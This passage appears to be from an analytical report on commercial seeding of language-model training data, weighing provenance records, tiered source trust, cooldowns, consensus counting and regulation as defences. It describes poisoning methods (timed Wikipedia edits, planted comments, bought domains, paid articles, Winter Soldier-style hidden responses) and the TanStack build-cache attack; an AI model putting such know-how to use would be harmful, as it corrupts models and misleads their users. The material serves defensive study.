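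A hash is useless here because the planted sentence was already in the article when Wikipedia copied it. The copy is authentic, and a signature from Wikipedia would be valid. Any measure defeats the attack if it makes the time a bad edit must survive before the copy becomes final (d) longer than the time editors need to notice it (Δ). Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker cannot tell when to make the edit. With an average Δ of 2.5 hours, that would protect about 90% of articles. Or it could hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

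Even then, one bad edit in ten gets through, because Δ is an average. Fewer people watch quiet articles and small language editions. A delay also works only if somebody recognises the edit as bad. Graffiti is easy to spot, but a sentence saying that a liver tablet "is widely used", with a plausible footnote, could stay for years.

Delay does even less against the sellers described earlier, who publish on accounts they control, often for months, and don't need to act quickly. Carlini and colleagues concede that their defences don't extend to general web crawls such as Common Crawl, which have no trusted original to compare against, no editor to catch a bad change and no normal limit on how much a page may change. The NSA and its partners make the same point. They suggest relying on agreement between many websites, which has its own problems, and advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled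 data not to use it for now. So the agencies that recommend signed records most strongly don't expect those records to keep planted pages out of a crawl.

### After someone finds a campaign

The best argument for using records against seeding is that they help a developer who learns of a seeding campaign find out where the text went. Software companies faced a similar problem with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that could be as many as twelve layers deep in another program. A company could not repair its products until it knew which of them contained the component.

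Suppose a developer had trained on Chinese web text and then read about the network of promotional accounts described earlier. With good records, an engineer could look up the articles' addresses in the crawl and trace which ones survived extraction and filtering, including copies kept under another site's address. The training attestations would show which models had learned from them, and records for later stages would show which models other teams had built on top of those. The engineer could then remove the articles from the next corpus and question the affected models about the brands with web search turned off. Such questioning is one of the tests missing from every case of commercial seeding described so far, so records could also help establish whether sellers are influencing trained models at all.

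If the developer still has the corpus, it can search for the brand names, and for a single invented product that may be enough. For real companies the search is too imprecise, because some of the pages that name the network's clients are honest coverage. A search for the bicycle maker's name would return real customers' reviews along with the advertisements, whereas a search by account would mostly avoid those reviews.

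For this to work, the crawler's records should include the account or byline shown on each page, even if unverified. SLSA similarly accepts pseudonyms for programmers, because a name's history can be informative even when nobody knows who is behind it. A fake news account may have put the same name on hundreds of articles, so a developer who identifies one of them can find the rest. A signed crawl record also preserves evidence that a page carried certain text on a certain day, which is useful if the seller deletes the text once the campaign becomes public.

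Tracing planted text through signed records requires someone to discover the campaign first, and the records will not connect an article to a thorough rewrite of it on an unrelated site. Removing the text from a trained model is also much harder than finding it. Few companies would repeat weeks of pretraining to remove planted bicycle rankings, so most removals would benefit only the next model. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue for tracing in general terms, with examples such as a compromised training system, but do not test it on planted text. Still, without the records, a company that learned of a campaign would have no reliable way to tell which models it had affected.

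### Do source lists help the sellers?

An obvious objection is that good records of sources would also help sellers target those sources. The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template of July 2025 calls for a list of the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. A marketing agency could use such a summary to choose where to publish.

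The worry has some basis. Both attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe depend on public information, one on the list of addresses and the other on the copying schedule. A developer that crawls the web itself might also reveal a few specialist sites that a seller would never have thought of, and the developer will probably return to them for its next model.

For most sellers, though, the summary would add little. They can already search Common Crawl's archive for a site and see which pages assistants cite, and they already know that developers value Reddit. The bicycle maker's agency found its three platforms without the summary. A list of large domains also wouldn't show sellers which pages survived the filters.

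Much more detailed disclosure, however, would let agencies prove to their clients that an article was in a training corpus, which they can't do now. If a developer published the hash of every document in its corpus, along with the code that prepared the documents, an agency could run its own article through the code and check whether the hash of the result was on the list.

A developer can, however, keep the record private and release only the root of the Merkle tree, a single hash from which nobody can work out what the corpus contains. This commits the developer to one exact corpus, and an auditor with access to the details can later confirm that nothing has changed. Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to allow this kind of selective access, mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data. But outside researchers, who are often the ones who uncover campaigns, could not check a secret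 corpus for the articles they find. A developer could answer their queries case by case, which would be slower than open data but would give agencies much less to sell.

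## The case for sorting sources by how far they are trusted

A developer who knows where each page came from can use that knowledge before training, as well as after a campaign comes to light. No company can check billions of pages, but it can decide that an encyclopedia deserves more confidence than a website registered last week. This approach, called tiered trust, means sorting sources into classes by how well someone vets them and treating their text differently in training. Graf and colleagues recommend parts of such a scheme, as do the NSA and its partners, but neither group sets out a complete one.

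Grading sources is far less work than grading pages because a small share of sites supplies most of the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the top 2% of sites account for 65.1% of DCLM, a large open web corpus, and the top 0.2% for 41.6%. If the 34.2 million domains in Common Crawl's November 2026 archive followed the same pattern, the top 0.2% would be about 68,000 sites. Ten reviewers who each graded 100 sites a day would need about 14 weeks to grade them. Automatic rules would have to handle the rest.

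### Four tiers

A workable scheme could look like this, with weights and waiting times that are only illustrative.

| Tier | Examples | Sampling weight | Filtering | Waiting time | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed or edited sources | Encyclopedias, court opinions, news archives | 1.0 | Remove labelled advertising | One month, for corrections | Check the publisher's editing rules |
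| Established sites | Universities, known companies, long-running blogs | 0.7 | Also look for unlabelled promotion | One month | Check again when the owner changes |
| Open user posts | Forums, reviews, comments | 0.3 | Also look for the same claim across accounts | Three months, for moderation | Read suspicious groups of accounts |
| Unknown domains | New sites, sites with no named publisher | 0.1 | Strictest rules | Until several crawls have found the site | Read a random sample |

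A sampling weight of 0.1 means that the training program uses about one in ten of a tier's documents. One page can contain text from two tiers. The boot review might count as text from an established site and the readers' comments beneath it as open user posts.

Developers already weight their text, but mostly by how much it improves a model's test scores. The mixing method that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, described in *Olmix* (2026), does not measure whether a source is honest. The method does show that graded weights are practical, and Ettinger and colleagues found that repeating the better documents consistently beat discarding everything below a cut-off. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that the best models in its tests had trained on all available sources. Both results favour keeping doubtful text at a low weight over excluding it, at least for the model's general ability.

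A source can be high in quality but low in trust, however. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another openly documented model, lists the forums of Stack Exchange and Hacker News among its high-quality sources. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a late stage of training in which Ai2 repeated Stack Exchange questions and answers up to four times. These sites contain a lot of clear, useful writing, but the public can open accounts and post there. A developer who graded sources by trust would probably put them in the third tier.

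Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has a sound basis for choosing trustworthy domains, and the NSA and its partners call such choices "ad-hoc and insufficient" in their guidance. The agencies also tell organisations in the same guidance to use only authoritative sources as far as possible, so they presumably object to relying on a list of domains alone. A developer could grade sources less arbitrarily by having people read a random sample from each tier and giving less weight to any tier with a lot of planted text. The reviewers would miss well-disguised promotion, so the tiers would still look cleaner than they are.

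### What a low weight achieves

Suppose an agency gets 1,000 planted documents past the filters. Of these, 900 are on unknown domains with a weight of 0.1, and 100 are on sites with a weight of 1.0. The effective count, meaning the number of planted documents the model can be expected to see, is

900 × 0.1 + 100 × 1.0 = 90 + 100 = 190.

The weights have removed 81% of the campaign, a large gain for a measure that takes little effort. But the 100 documents on trusted sites now make up 53% of what remains, up from a tenth of the original campaign. Giving unknown domains a weight of zero would still leave those 100. If the developer also repeated the trusted text four times, as Ai2 did with Stack Exchange, the effective count would rise to 490, with 82% of it from the trusted sites.

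A seller who knows the weights will move to sites with higher ones. One article on a site with a weight of 1.0 counts as much as ten on sites with a weight of 0.1, so it is the better buy if it costs less than ten times as much. The GEO package mentioned earlier cost $14 for 13 posts, or about $1.08 each. If those posts had a weight of 0.1, a full-weight placement would be the better buy below about $11. A respected magazine would presumably charge far more, and its editor might refuse. Much of the protection comes from the price and the risk of refusal, so a tier should have a high weight only if getting into it is expensive or difficult.

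### Telling the model about the source

A developer can also label a text with its source, rather than change how often it appears in training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that putting a page's web address before its text during training improved the model's later test results. Part of the benefit came from the domain name, which usually carries information about format and quality. A developer could add a tier label in the same way, hoping the model learns to rely less on the lower tiers.

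There is some evidence that models can learn which sources are more reliable. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. The training examples agreed with one outlet more often than with the other, and the model learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a label affects how a model learns new statements. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and put one of two random tags in front of each definition. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with a set of questions and answers about the person, while definitions with the other never did. In the second stage, the model saw new definitions with the same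 tags but no questions or answers about them. When asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the definitions with the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. The difference was small, but larger in bigger models.

One result complicates the use of labels against seeding. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions carrying a tag that was new to it than with those carrying the reliable tag. They could not explain this. A model might therefore give more weight to an unfamiliar source than to a proven one, which would defeat the purpose of a tier label. The experiments also gave the model plenty of evidence about which source was wrong, but few pages contradict an advertisement for an obscure dehumidifier, so a model might never learn that the advertisement's source is unreliable.

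### Waiting before using new text

Software distributors have used tiers and delays for a long time. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, contrasts npm, where a new package is available worldwide within seconds of being published, with curated collections such as Fedora and Homebrew, where someone other than the developer reviews a package before users get it. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, adds a delay. New uploads go first to a branch called unstable, move to the testing branch after 2 to 10 days, and reach the stable branch only through a separate release process.

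Open registries have recently begun to imitate this with a cooldown, a minimum age that a release must reach before a tool will install it, because many attacks are short. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attacker who stole an npm maintainer's login in September 2025 and published malicious versions of packages downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. The community caught them in about two hours, but an automatic updater can install a new release within minutes. Nesbitt reports that eight of ten attacks examined by William Woodruff, who made the case for cooldowns in November 2025, had a window of opportunity of less than a week. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (July 2026) announced that its updating tool would wait three days by default, except for security fixes. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of its extensions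 by two hours but exempts publishers it trusts, so the delay already depends on the publisher's trust tier.

A delay would do little harm to a pretraining corpus. Olmo 3's newest web text was already about a year old when the model came out, so another month would hardly matter. It is harder to say what would happen during the wait.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that a cooldown works only because other people install the new release first, suffer the damage and raise the alarm. For web text, the people who raise the alarm are mainly moderators and editors. The moderators of the Reddit forum on supplements, for example, were banning promotional posts about peptides. A crawler that returned to the forum after three months and kept only the posts that were still there would benefit from their work. (This is free-riding too, since many moderators are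 volunteers.)

Nobody does this for an article posted on an account the seller controls. A malicious package does visible damage, so the registry takes it down, but a flattering article about a bicycle can stay up long after a three-month wait ends. GitHub similarly says that a software cooldown does little against an attacker who plants something and lets it lie dormant.

A waiting rule also needs a reliable date. Nesbitt gives the example of a GitHub component released yesterday with code that was 100 days old. Dependabot uses the code's date, so the component passes a seven-day cooldown. The owner of a web page can put any date on it, so a model developer should count from the day a crawler first recorded the text.

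Removing duplicates can undo the benefit of waiting before using new text. *K2-V2*, like Ai2, keeps the most recent of several near-copies, which is the version people have had the least time to check. A safer rule would keep the most recent version that is already old enough to use.

### Three controls for readers' comments

Graf and colleagues, who studied planted comments, propose three changes to the curation pipeline but tested none of them. The most direct is to treat comments separately from the page's own text. Because quality filters evaluate whole documents, a planted comment under a good boot review can enter the corpus along with the review. An extraction program could remove the comments, or keep them as separate text and apply stricter filters to them. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comment systems that the researchers found, so a program that recognised the layout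 of a few popular systems could handle most comments. Deleting all comments would be simpler but would also lose useful corrections, such as a reader's remark that the boots leak.

Another control marks down or flags pages where people can post without an account. In one part of the study, 84,429 of the 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) had open forms like this. Penalizing the whole page would be unfair to the boot reviewer, so the control works better combined with separate extraction. It also gives sellers a reason to register accounts. Registering is a modest obstacle for an agency that already runs hundreds of accounts, but it leaves a name that the developer can trace.

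The remaining control compares snapshots of the same page over time. If the review has four comments in the June crawl and five in the July crawl, the new comment gets a higher risk score. This signal is weak for any one page because most new comments are legitimate. It would be stronger across the whole crawl, where a program could detect that 300 old pages had all gained a comment about the same liver tablet in one month. The method doesn't work without an earlier snapshot, and Common Crawl had none for about 35% of the addresses in its November 2026 crawl.

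Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating. These measures apply only to text that outsiders add to someone else's page, so they don't affect an article that a seller publishes on its own site or on a page whose owner has agreed to carry it.

### Counting independent sites

The NSA and its partners distrust lists of good domains, so they recommend checking web-crawled data by consensus. In their example, a developer accepts a captioned image only if the same image and caption appear on many websites. An attacker would then have to plant the image and caption on many sites. The idea comes from Carlini and colleagues, who left the details to future work. Consensus is harder to check for text than for captioned images, because a program has to recognise that two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

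The number of sites that make a claim about a product mostly measures publicity, which agencies sell. Suppose a rule keeps a claim only if at least 20 separate sites make it. A claim that an agency has placed on 200 sites for a client passes, while honest reviews of a two-person workshop's excellent bicycle bag fail because only five sites have published them. No threshold keeps the reviews and removes the agency's claim, because both pass at five or below, only the agency's claim passes from 6 to 200, and neither passes above 200.

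The rule therefore depends on counting only independent sources. If one agency placed all 200 articles, they should count as one source. Carlini and colleagues compare the problem to reaching agreement in systems such as blockchains, where one participant may pretend to be many. A developer could look for shared wording, common ownership, publication on the same day, or accounts that promote the same set of obscure brands, the kind of pattern that exposed the Chinese network. If these checks reduce the 200 sites to 12 groups, the seeded claim fails the test, as the bicycle bag still does. Manufacturing a consensus also becomes harder, because the agency has to vary the text, the timing and the publishers.

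It also matters whether the developer counts accounts or sites. In the Chinese network, counting accounts would give thousands of apparent witnesses, while counting sites would give three. But counting sites would also reduce all the genuine customers on those platforms to three witnesses.

Some pipelines favor repeated text without testing whether the copies are independent. *K2-V2* removed near-copies from its web text but then gave more weight to documents that had had more of them. A document with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and the weight rose in steps to 10 for more than 1,000 copies. Under those weights, an advertisement that 40 sites republished would count five times as much as an honest review that appeared once. Later crawls of a slightly changed page can also count as copies, so a seller could raise an article's weight just by leaving it online. *K2-V2* describes duplication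 as only an indirect sign of quality, and it is an especially poor one when someone is paying for the copies.

A narrower consensus rule would harm small producers less. The developer could require many independent sources for claims of superiority, such as a bicycle maker's title of "king", but accept one decent source for a plain description of a product. The workshop's reviews would stay in the data, although any sentence calling the bag the best on the market might not.

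### When trusted places become the target

All these methods share a weakness. The more weight a developer gives a source, the more a seller gains by placing content there. Social Media Today observes that Reddit's prominence in AI answers already makes it a useful place to promote a brand, even to people who don't read the site.

Licensed data can still contain commercially seeded text. A data licence is a contract under which a site supplies its text to a developer. It establishes who runs the site and that the developer may use the text. If the site delivers the text directly, the developer can also confirm that nobody altered it on the way. But a licence with a forum does not establish who wrote a post, whether anyone paid for it, or whether it is true. If the moderators missed a peptide seller's post, the developer would receive it along with the rest of the forum's text.

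A developer can put a licensed forum in the tier for open user posts and reserve the top tier for sources with editors. It can also use the contract to ask for information that a crawler can't collect, such as the age of each account and a continuing list of the posts that moderators remove. Identity checks are another option. PPC Land's *reddit hits 726m revenue as ai powered ads drive 70 growth* reports that Reddit has introduced verified profiles, which let businesses, journalists and others confirm who they are. But these are optional, so a company that wants to pass as a satisfied customer will use an ordinary account. Giving verified posts more weight might mainly amplify companies that openly praise themselves.

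Buying an expired domain offers a way into the tier of established sites. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers already routinely buy lapsed domains to exploit the trust people still place in them, for instance to spread malware or take over email addresses. Under a tiered scheme, the buyer of an old hiking blog's address would also inherit the blog's weight. A fairly strong defence is to tie each grade to a publisher's period of ownership, so that a lapse in registration sends the domain back to the unknown tier. Text that crawlers collected before the lapse can keep its old grade. A private sale is harder to detect because the registration may never lapse, but a sudden change of subject or author would be a reason to review the grade.

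Sponsored articles get into good publications with the owner's consent. Graf and colleagues left them out of their study of advertising because the publisher chooses or approves the content, which makes such articles hard to place at the scale they were considering. A seller facing weighted tiers doesn't need that scale, as the example of the 100 trusted documents shows. Where a publication labels its sponsored articles, a filter can remove them, and a licence can require the labels to be machine-readable. A developer can also downgrade a publication's sponsored section without penalising its reporters. None of these measures reveals a payment that both sides conceal. The developer can only demote any publication caught concealing one, which gives the publisher a reason to refuse such payments if the licence is worth more than the advertisements.

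Wikipedia would be in the top tier of almost any scheme, and Ai2 repeated its wiki text up to four times in the longest version of OLMo 2's late training mix. Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, but a paid editor can ignore the rule. The one-day hold that Carlini and colleagues proposed relies on volunteers to reverse bad edits, and volunteers may never reverse a careful paid edit. A developer could wait longer, keep only sentences that remain after several unrelated editors have changed the article, and give less weight to articles about companies and products. These steps would remove most vandalism and some clumsy advertising, but an editor who writes in a neutral tone and cites real magazine reviews would probably still get through.

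## The case that origin is the wrong thing to check

The paid Wikipedia editor who gets past every tier leaves an accurate record. The edit history gives the account, the minute and each changed word. To sceptics of signed records and trust tiers, cases like this suggest that developers are checking the wrong thing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- A record of origin establishes who published a text and that nobody has altered it since.
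- A company that seeds text publishes it under a true identity and wants it to arrive unaltered.
- If planted text passes a check as easily as honest text does, the check cannot keep the planted text out.
- Therefore, checks of origin cannot keep commercial seeding out of a corpus.

The pieces of this argument come from several writers on software and data security, none of whom had advertising in mind.

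### Is the argument sound?

The premise about records is true of a single record, and even slightly overstates what one contains, since a crawler's entry for the boot review doesn't include an author. A developer can learn more by reading many records together. They can infer little from one article praising a dehumidifier, but they can infer a good deal about an account's purpose if it has praised one unknown brand after another, from dehumidifiers to cat food.

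The claim that sellers use their true identity needs more qualification. Some do, such as a bootmaker who writes on the company's own website. Others invent hospital doctors or pose as satisfied customers on Reddit. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a complaint that the US Department of Justice and the Illinois attorney general filed against Premium Home Service on 11 May 2026. They allege that the firm posed as a home repair business but employed no technicians, and created fake online listings with local phone numbers and addresses near its customers' homes. Checking the legal identity of whoever posted such a listing would probably expose it. A seller who invented a hospital doctor would also struggle to produce the hospital's signature.

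But "true identity" can mean either the account or the company behind it. If an agency runs an account with a name like a news outlet's, every signature on the account's articles will be valid, because the account did publish them. To catch the deception, someone would have to find out which company runs the account and who paid for the article, neither of which a signature establishes.

Agencies can also work without false names. An employee of one GEO agency told Beijing Youth Daily that it pays news websites, including local and trade publications, because models give recognised media more weight. The employee said it also uses accounts on web portals to publish articles that the news sites would reject and to publish cheaply in bulk. A local news site that runs a paid article is a real publisher using its own name, and the seller conceals only the payment.

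Sellers usually want their text to arrive unaltered, but they benefit if it loses its advertising label. A site may put that label in a banner above the article, and an extraction program may drop the banner along with the menus. An attested pipeline would accurately record the removal.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that checking origin is not enough. Origin checks can stop some impostors and push other sellers towards real publishers, who charge more, but they cannot stop a seller that pays a real publisher or uses its own name.

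### The TanStack attack

A recent software attack shows how a harmful product can have valid records. TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages on npm, 84 in total.

According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), installing one ran code that collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the private keys that developers use to log in to servers. The code then looked up other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same code added. SLSA's maintainers report that the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*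 that the attack reached it the same day. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence of tampering in the code that Grafana delivers to users.

The attackers did not need to forge a signature. They worked through TanStack's own automated build process, in three steps:

1. TanStack used GitHub's build service, which runs a project's routine jobs. One job ran code that outsiders had proposed, and ran it with the trusted project's privileges. The attackers submitted a proposal containing hostile code.
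2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that different jobs share to save time.
3. When TanStack's genuine release job ran, it loaded the planted files. They took from the machine's memory the temporary token with which the job proves its identity, and used it to publish the malicious packages directly.

The packages therefore carried accurate attestations that named the correct repository, release job and branch. An installer that ran the checks described earlier for the sunrise package would have accepted all 84 versions.

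According to SLSA, the packages' attestations had valid signatures, but contrary to several reports, the build platform did not meet Build Level 3, the highest on SLSA's build track. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent a build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or affecting a later build's environment. The attack did all three, so a platform that enforced these rules would have blocked it. SLSA's maintainers also defend Level 2, which protects against an impostor who registers a lookalike package but cannot produce provenance from the genuine repository.

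This defence is convincing about the attack but less reassuring about how people use attestations. If published reports got the level wrong, an ordinary developer who sees a valid signature may well get it wrong too. The maintainers advise users to verify which level their build service achieves.

Their concessions matter more for web text. They write that an attestation records what happened but doesn't establish that the producer intended the result. Once hostile code runs inside a trusted build, no rule about the attestation can fix the problem. A rule requiring the expected build service would have let these packages through, because the attackers had used that service. The unsafe job that let the attackers in falls outside SLSA's scope. Even Level 3 doesn't ensure that the source code was written with good intentions, and it moves trust from individual developers to whoever controls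 the shared build process.

The attack did leave a clue in the build, where both jobs that published malicious packages ended with a status of "failure". Standard SLSA tools don't check that status, but the maintainers estimate that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes. They also recommend independent rebuilding, in which someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. Web text can't be checked this way, because nobody can rebuild a boot review from its source.

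The TanStack attack is good evidence that a valid attestation can accompany something harmful, but it is rather weak evidence about seeding. TanStack was hijacked and did not want the malicious versions to exist. Their withdrawal was under way when GitHub published its advisory less than five hours later. A seller, however, wants its articles to stay online. Better isolation between builds would have stopped the hijackers, but no build level would stop a bicycle maker from praising its own bicycles. A closer parallel is the developer who adds unwanted code to the sunrise package and still passes every check.

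### Gaps in existing security practice

Sherman (2025) reaches a related conclusion about data in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The study divides the data side of AI into seven components, such as training data, test data and model parameters, and compares the risks to each with established protections. Many of the risks are familiar; for example, encryption and access controls protect a file of model parameters much as they protect any other valuable file.

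Sherman identifies at least two risks that existing practice does not handle well: poisoned training data, and hidden behaviours that a trigger later activates. Like the hashes discussed earlier, integrity controls and encryption do nothing about text that someone planted before the scrape. Sherman therefore recommends filtering the data for poisoned examples.

However, Sherman also recommends checking origin through a "Know Your Supplier" policy, modelled partly on the checks that banks make on their customers. An organisation would find out who owns each supplier, where it is incorporated and how good its security is, and could require it to attest to the steps it takes against poisoning. If a university's website offers a dataset, Sherman would have the organisation ask whether the university made it or whether outsiders can upload whatever they like. A developer worried about seeding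 could ask the same about a news portal that hosts other people's accounts. A company that buys data from 20 vendors can make these enquiries, but nobody could make them for the 34.2 million domains in a monthly crawl. Sherman acknowledges that many free datasets have unclear chains of custody.

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that established methods provide for ordinary software but that AI systems lack. They discuss AI systems in general, so the consequences for seeding listed in the right-hand column are inferences.

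| Gap | What is missing | Possible consequence for seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Nobody can repeat a training run and get identical parameters to compare | Outsiders must trust the developer's statement about which corpus it used |
| Versioning | Users of an online model cannot always return to an earlier version | A tester who finds a brand preference in March may be unable to recheck it in May |
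| Observability | AI systems can change for the worse without producing an error | A model that starts to favour one dehumidifier seems to be working normally |
| Traceability | No system links a dataset to every model derived from it | A model trained on another model's answers may inherit its preferences, with no planted article in its own corpus |

The lack of traceability has already caused trouble. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. The Observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could automate the withdrawals.

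Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto move the verifiability gap rather than close it, because users must now trust whoever signs the attestation. An attacker who controls the training environment can obtain valid provenance for a poisoned run. The criticism is fair, but their solution is to improve the records. They propose separating the steps that give the same result every time from the training run, which doesn't. An outsider could repeat a text-cleaning step and compare hashes, while the developer would attest only to the procedure it followed in training. This would protect well against an insider who tampered with a filter, but for a planted article it would only confirm that the article had gone through every step correctly.

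### Reading the text

If origin reveals little about intent, a developer can look at what the text contains. Lian Yunbo, the researcher who distinguished retrieval from training, gave Beijing Youth Daily some signs that an AI answer may rest on planted material:

- Several assistants suddenly describe a new brand as well established, in nearly the same words.
- The cited pages quote one another or repeat marketing copy, with no original report, regulator's document or genuine customer behind them.
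- The answer praises one product heavily, plays down its rivals, or repeats the same marketing phrases.

A program could look for similar signs in a corpus, but it would make many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that sellers planted one in every 1,000 of the roughly 3.15 billion web documents in Ai2's final mix. A classifier that caught 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would remove about 2.8 million planted documents and 31 million legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate documents for each planted one.

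Nobody would accept those results from an email filter. In a corpus, they would mean losing about 1% of the documents, which a developer might tolerate if the errors were random. They probably wouldn't be, because enthusiastic customers write a lot like marketers. The filter would be most likely to discard honest praise, which would hurt small firms because they have little of it.

A harder problem is that planted text can look ordinary. Lian warned that subtle manipulation lies in the combined effect of many articles. A single article may read like routine publicity, and only someone who compares the whole batch will notice that every article supports the same answer. A filter that scores each document separately cannot make that comparison.

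A further limit is that even a perfect reader could miss some poisoning. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, in *Winter Soldier*, trained language models from scratch and showed that planted text can teach a model a response that appears nowhere in its training data, so searching the corpus for that response would find nothing. The researchers present the method partly as a way for dataset owners to detect whether a developer has trained on their data. A bicycle maker would have little reason to attempt anything so elaborate when a pleasant, well-written article is easier to produce.

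### Testing for unexplained preference

Testing the trained model avoids part of this difficulty, because the test does not depend on what the planted text looked like. A tester would turn off web search, ask the questions that customers ask, and count how often each brand comes up. A good model should mention leading brands often, so the tester needs to compare the counts with, for example, those from an earlier version of the model, those from other developers' models, or the brands' market shares. If a brand's count rises sharply with no new product, growth in sales or independent coverage to account for it, the model has an unexplained preference.

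Suppose one model names a small dehumidifier brand in 2% of its answers and its successor does so in 4%. A tester would need about 1,140 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. That is not many, but repeated answers to one question would not count as independent, so the tester would have to vary the questions widely.

The number of brands is a bigger problem. At the 5% level, a tester who checks 10,000 brands for which nothing has changed can expect about 500 false alarms. A stricter level of 0.1% would reduce that to about ten but require about 2,500 answers from each model. A developer could then investigate the remaining alarms by hand.

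A real change still doesn't prove that anyone planted text, since the brand may, for example, have won several awards. To find out, an engineer would have to find the documents about the brand in the corpus, see who published them, and perhaps train two small models, one with the suspicious articles and one without. Records of origin would make that search much easier.

Such tests are better suited to commercial seeding than to sabotage, because a seller's campaign has no secret trigger phrase for the tester to guess. But they can only be run after the developer has paid for training. Running them first on a small model trained on the same corpus would help, although a small model might not show every preference a large one would.

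### What platforms could do

Sellers need somewhere to publish, so the sceptics also want platforms to limit automated posting. A cap on posts per account would slow an agency that publishes a package of articles within half an hour. It would do less against the Chinese network described earlier, whose 1,985 accounts published an average of 235 articles each. An account can reach that total in a year by posting less than once a day, and a cap strict enough to prevent this would also restrict many genuine enthusiasts.

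A platform would do better to examine accounts in groups. It can often see which ones share a device, a phone number or a payment method, none of which a crawler records. It could then limit the whole group or require its operator to identify themselves. The main doubt is whether platforms would want to do this, because the news sites that sell placements earn money from them.

Lian recommended to Beijing Youth Daily that companies running assistants audit sources, mark down repetitive low-quality pages, and look for conflicting evidence. An assistant should not give a definite answer based on a single source when the question is about medicine, finance, public safety or major purchases. These measures mostly concern retrieval, but a developer could apply the first few to a pretraining corpus.

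The source grading reportedly used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows both how origin can help and why the sceptics object to relying on it. Zhang Dezhi, deputy secretary-general of the China Advertising Association, told the newspaper that DeepSeek's core sources include government websites, brands' registered official sites, reports from authoritative institutions and central state media. Local and trade media with a news licence are supporting sources, he said, and accounts without a licence are treated as high risk. Zhang thinks commercial claims found only on such accounts deserve particular suspicion.

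This grading would mark down most of the accounts in the Chinese network. It would also rate the bicycle maker's own registered website as a core source, and the local news sites where agencies buy articles as supporting sources. Some Chinese media experts want the government to go further and publish a list of approved sources for models. A place on that list would be very valuable, and the list would favour state media on subjects well beyond shopping.

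### Punishing undisclosed promotion

The sceptics' remaining proposal is to make undisclosed promotion expensive. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews in force since 21 October 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices, of which these are closest to seeding:

- writing, buying or spreading fake reviews, including AI-generated ones;
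- paying for reviews on condition that they express a particular opinion;
- publishing reviews by managers or employees without disclosing the connection;
- claiming that a site the company controls provides independent reviews.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. Posts in the GEO package mentioned earlier cost about $1.08 each. If American authorities fined a seller the maximum for just one fake review in every 10,000, the expected fine would be $5.31 per review, nearly five times that price. Even rare enforcement could make seeding much more expensive, if the rule applies. But the rule covers reviews and testimonials, and an article that ranks ten bicycle brands without claiming to describe a customer's experience may be neither.

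The FTC has enforced its rule fairly lightly. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that on 22 December 2025 the agency announced warning letters to ten companies and said it had set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The FTC had alleged that Rytr let subscribers generate false reviews, and the order barred it from offering any AI tool that writes them. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, the agency now considers the original complaint legally inadequate and the order an undue burden on AI innovation. The complaint against Premium Home Service followed in May 2026. These actions suggest that American authorities are more interested in businesses that use deceptive reviews than in those that supply the writing tools. None of the actions concerns text aimed at language models.

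The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits seeding more closely. It treats some practices as unfair in all circumstances, including paying for editorial content without making the payment clear, and posing as a consumer. An amendment that has applied since May 2022 added submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. A company that hides its payment for an article can therefore break the law even if every word of the article is true. But the directive was written to protect human readers, and it is less clear how a court would treat an article that a seller publishes mainly for crawlers and that hardly anyone reads.

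China has acted more directly against seeding. By June 2026 its internet regulator had begun a campaign against abuses of AI, with data poisoning as a priority. Zhang told Beijing Youth Daily that existing laws give the authorities some grounds to act. The Advertising Law covers false claims, advertising that isn't identifiable as such and the misuse of another person's name. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers misleading users and maliciously damaging a rival's reputation, and the Civil Code covers forged names and likenesses.

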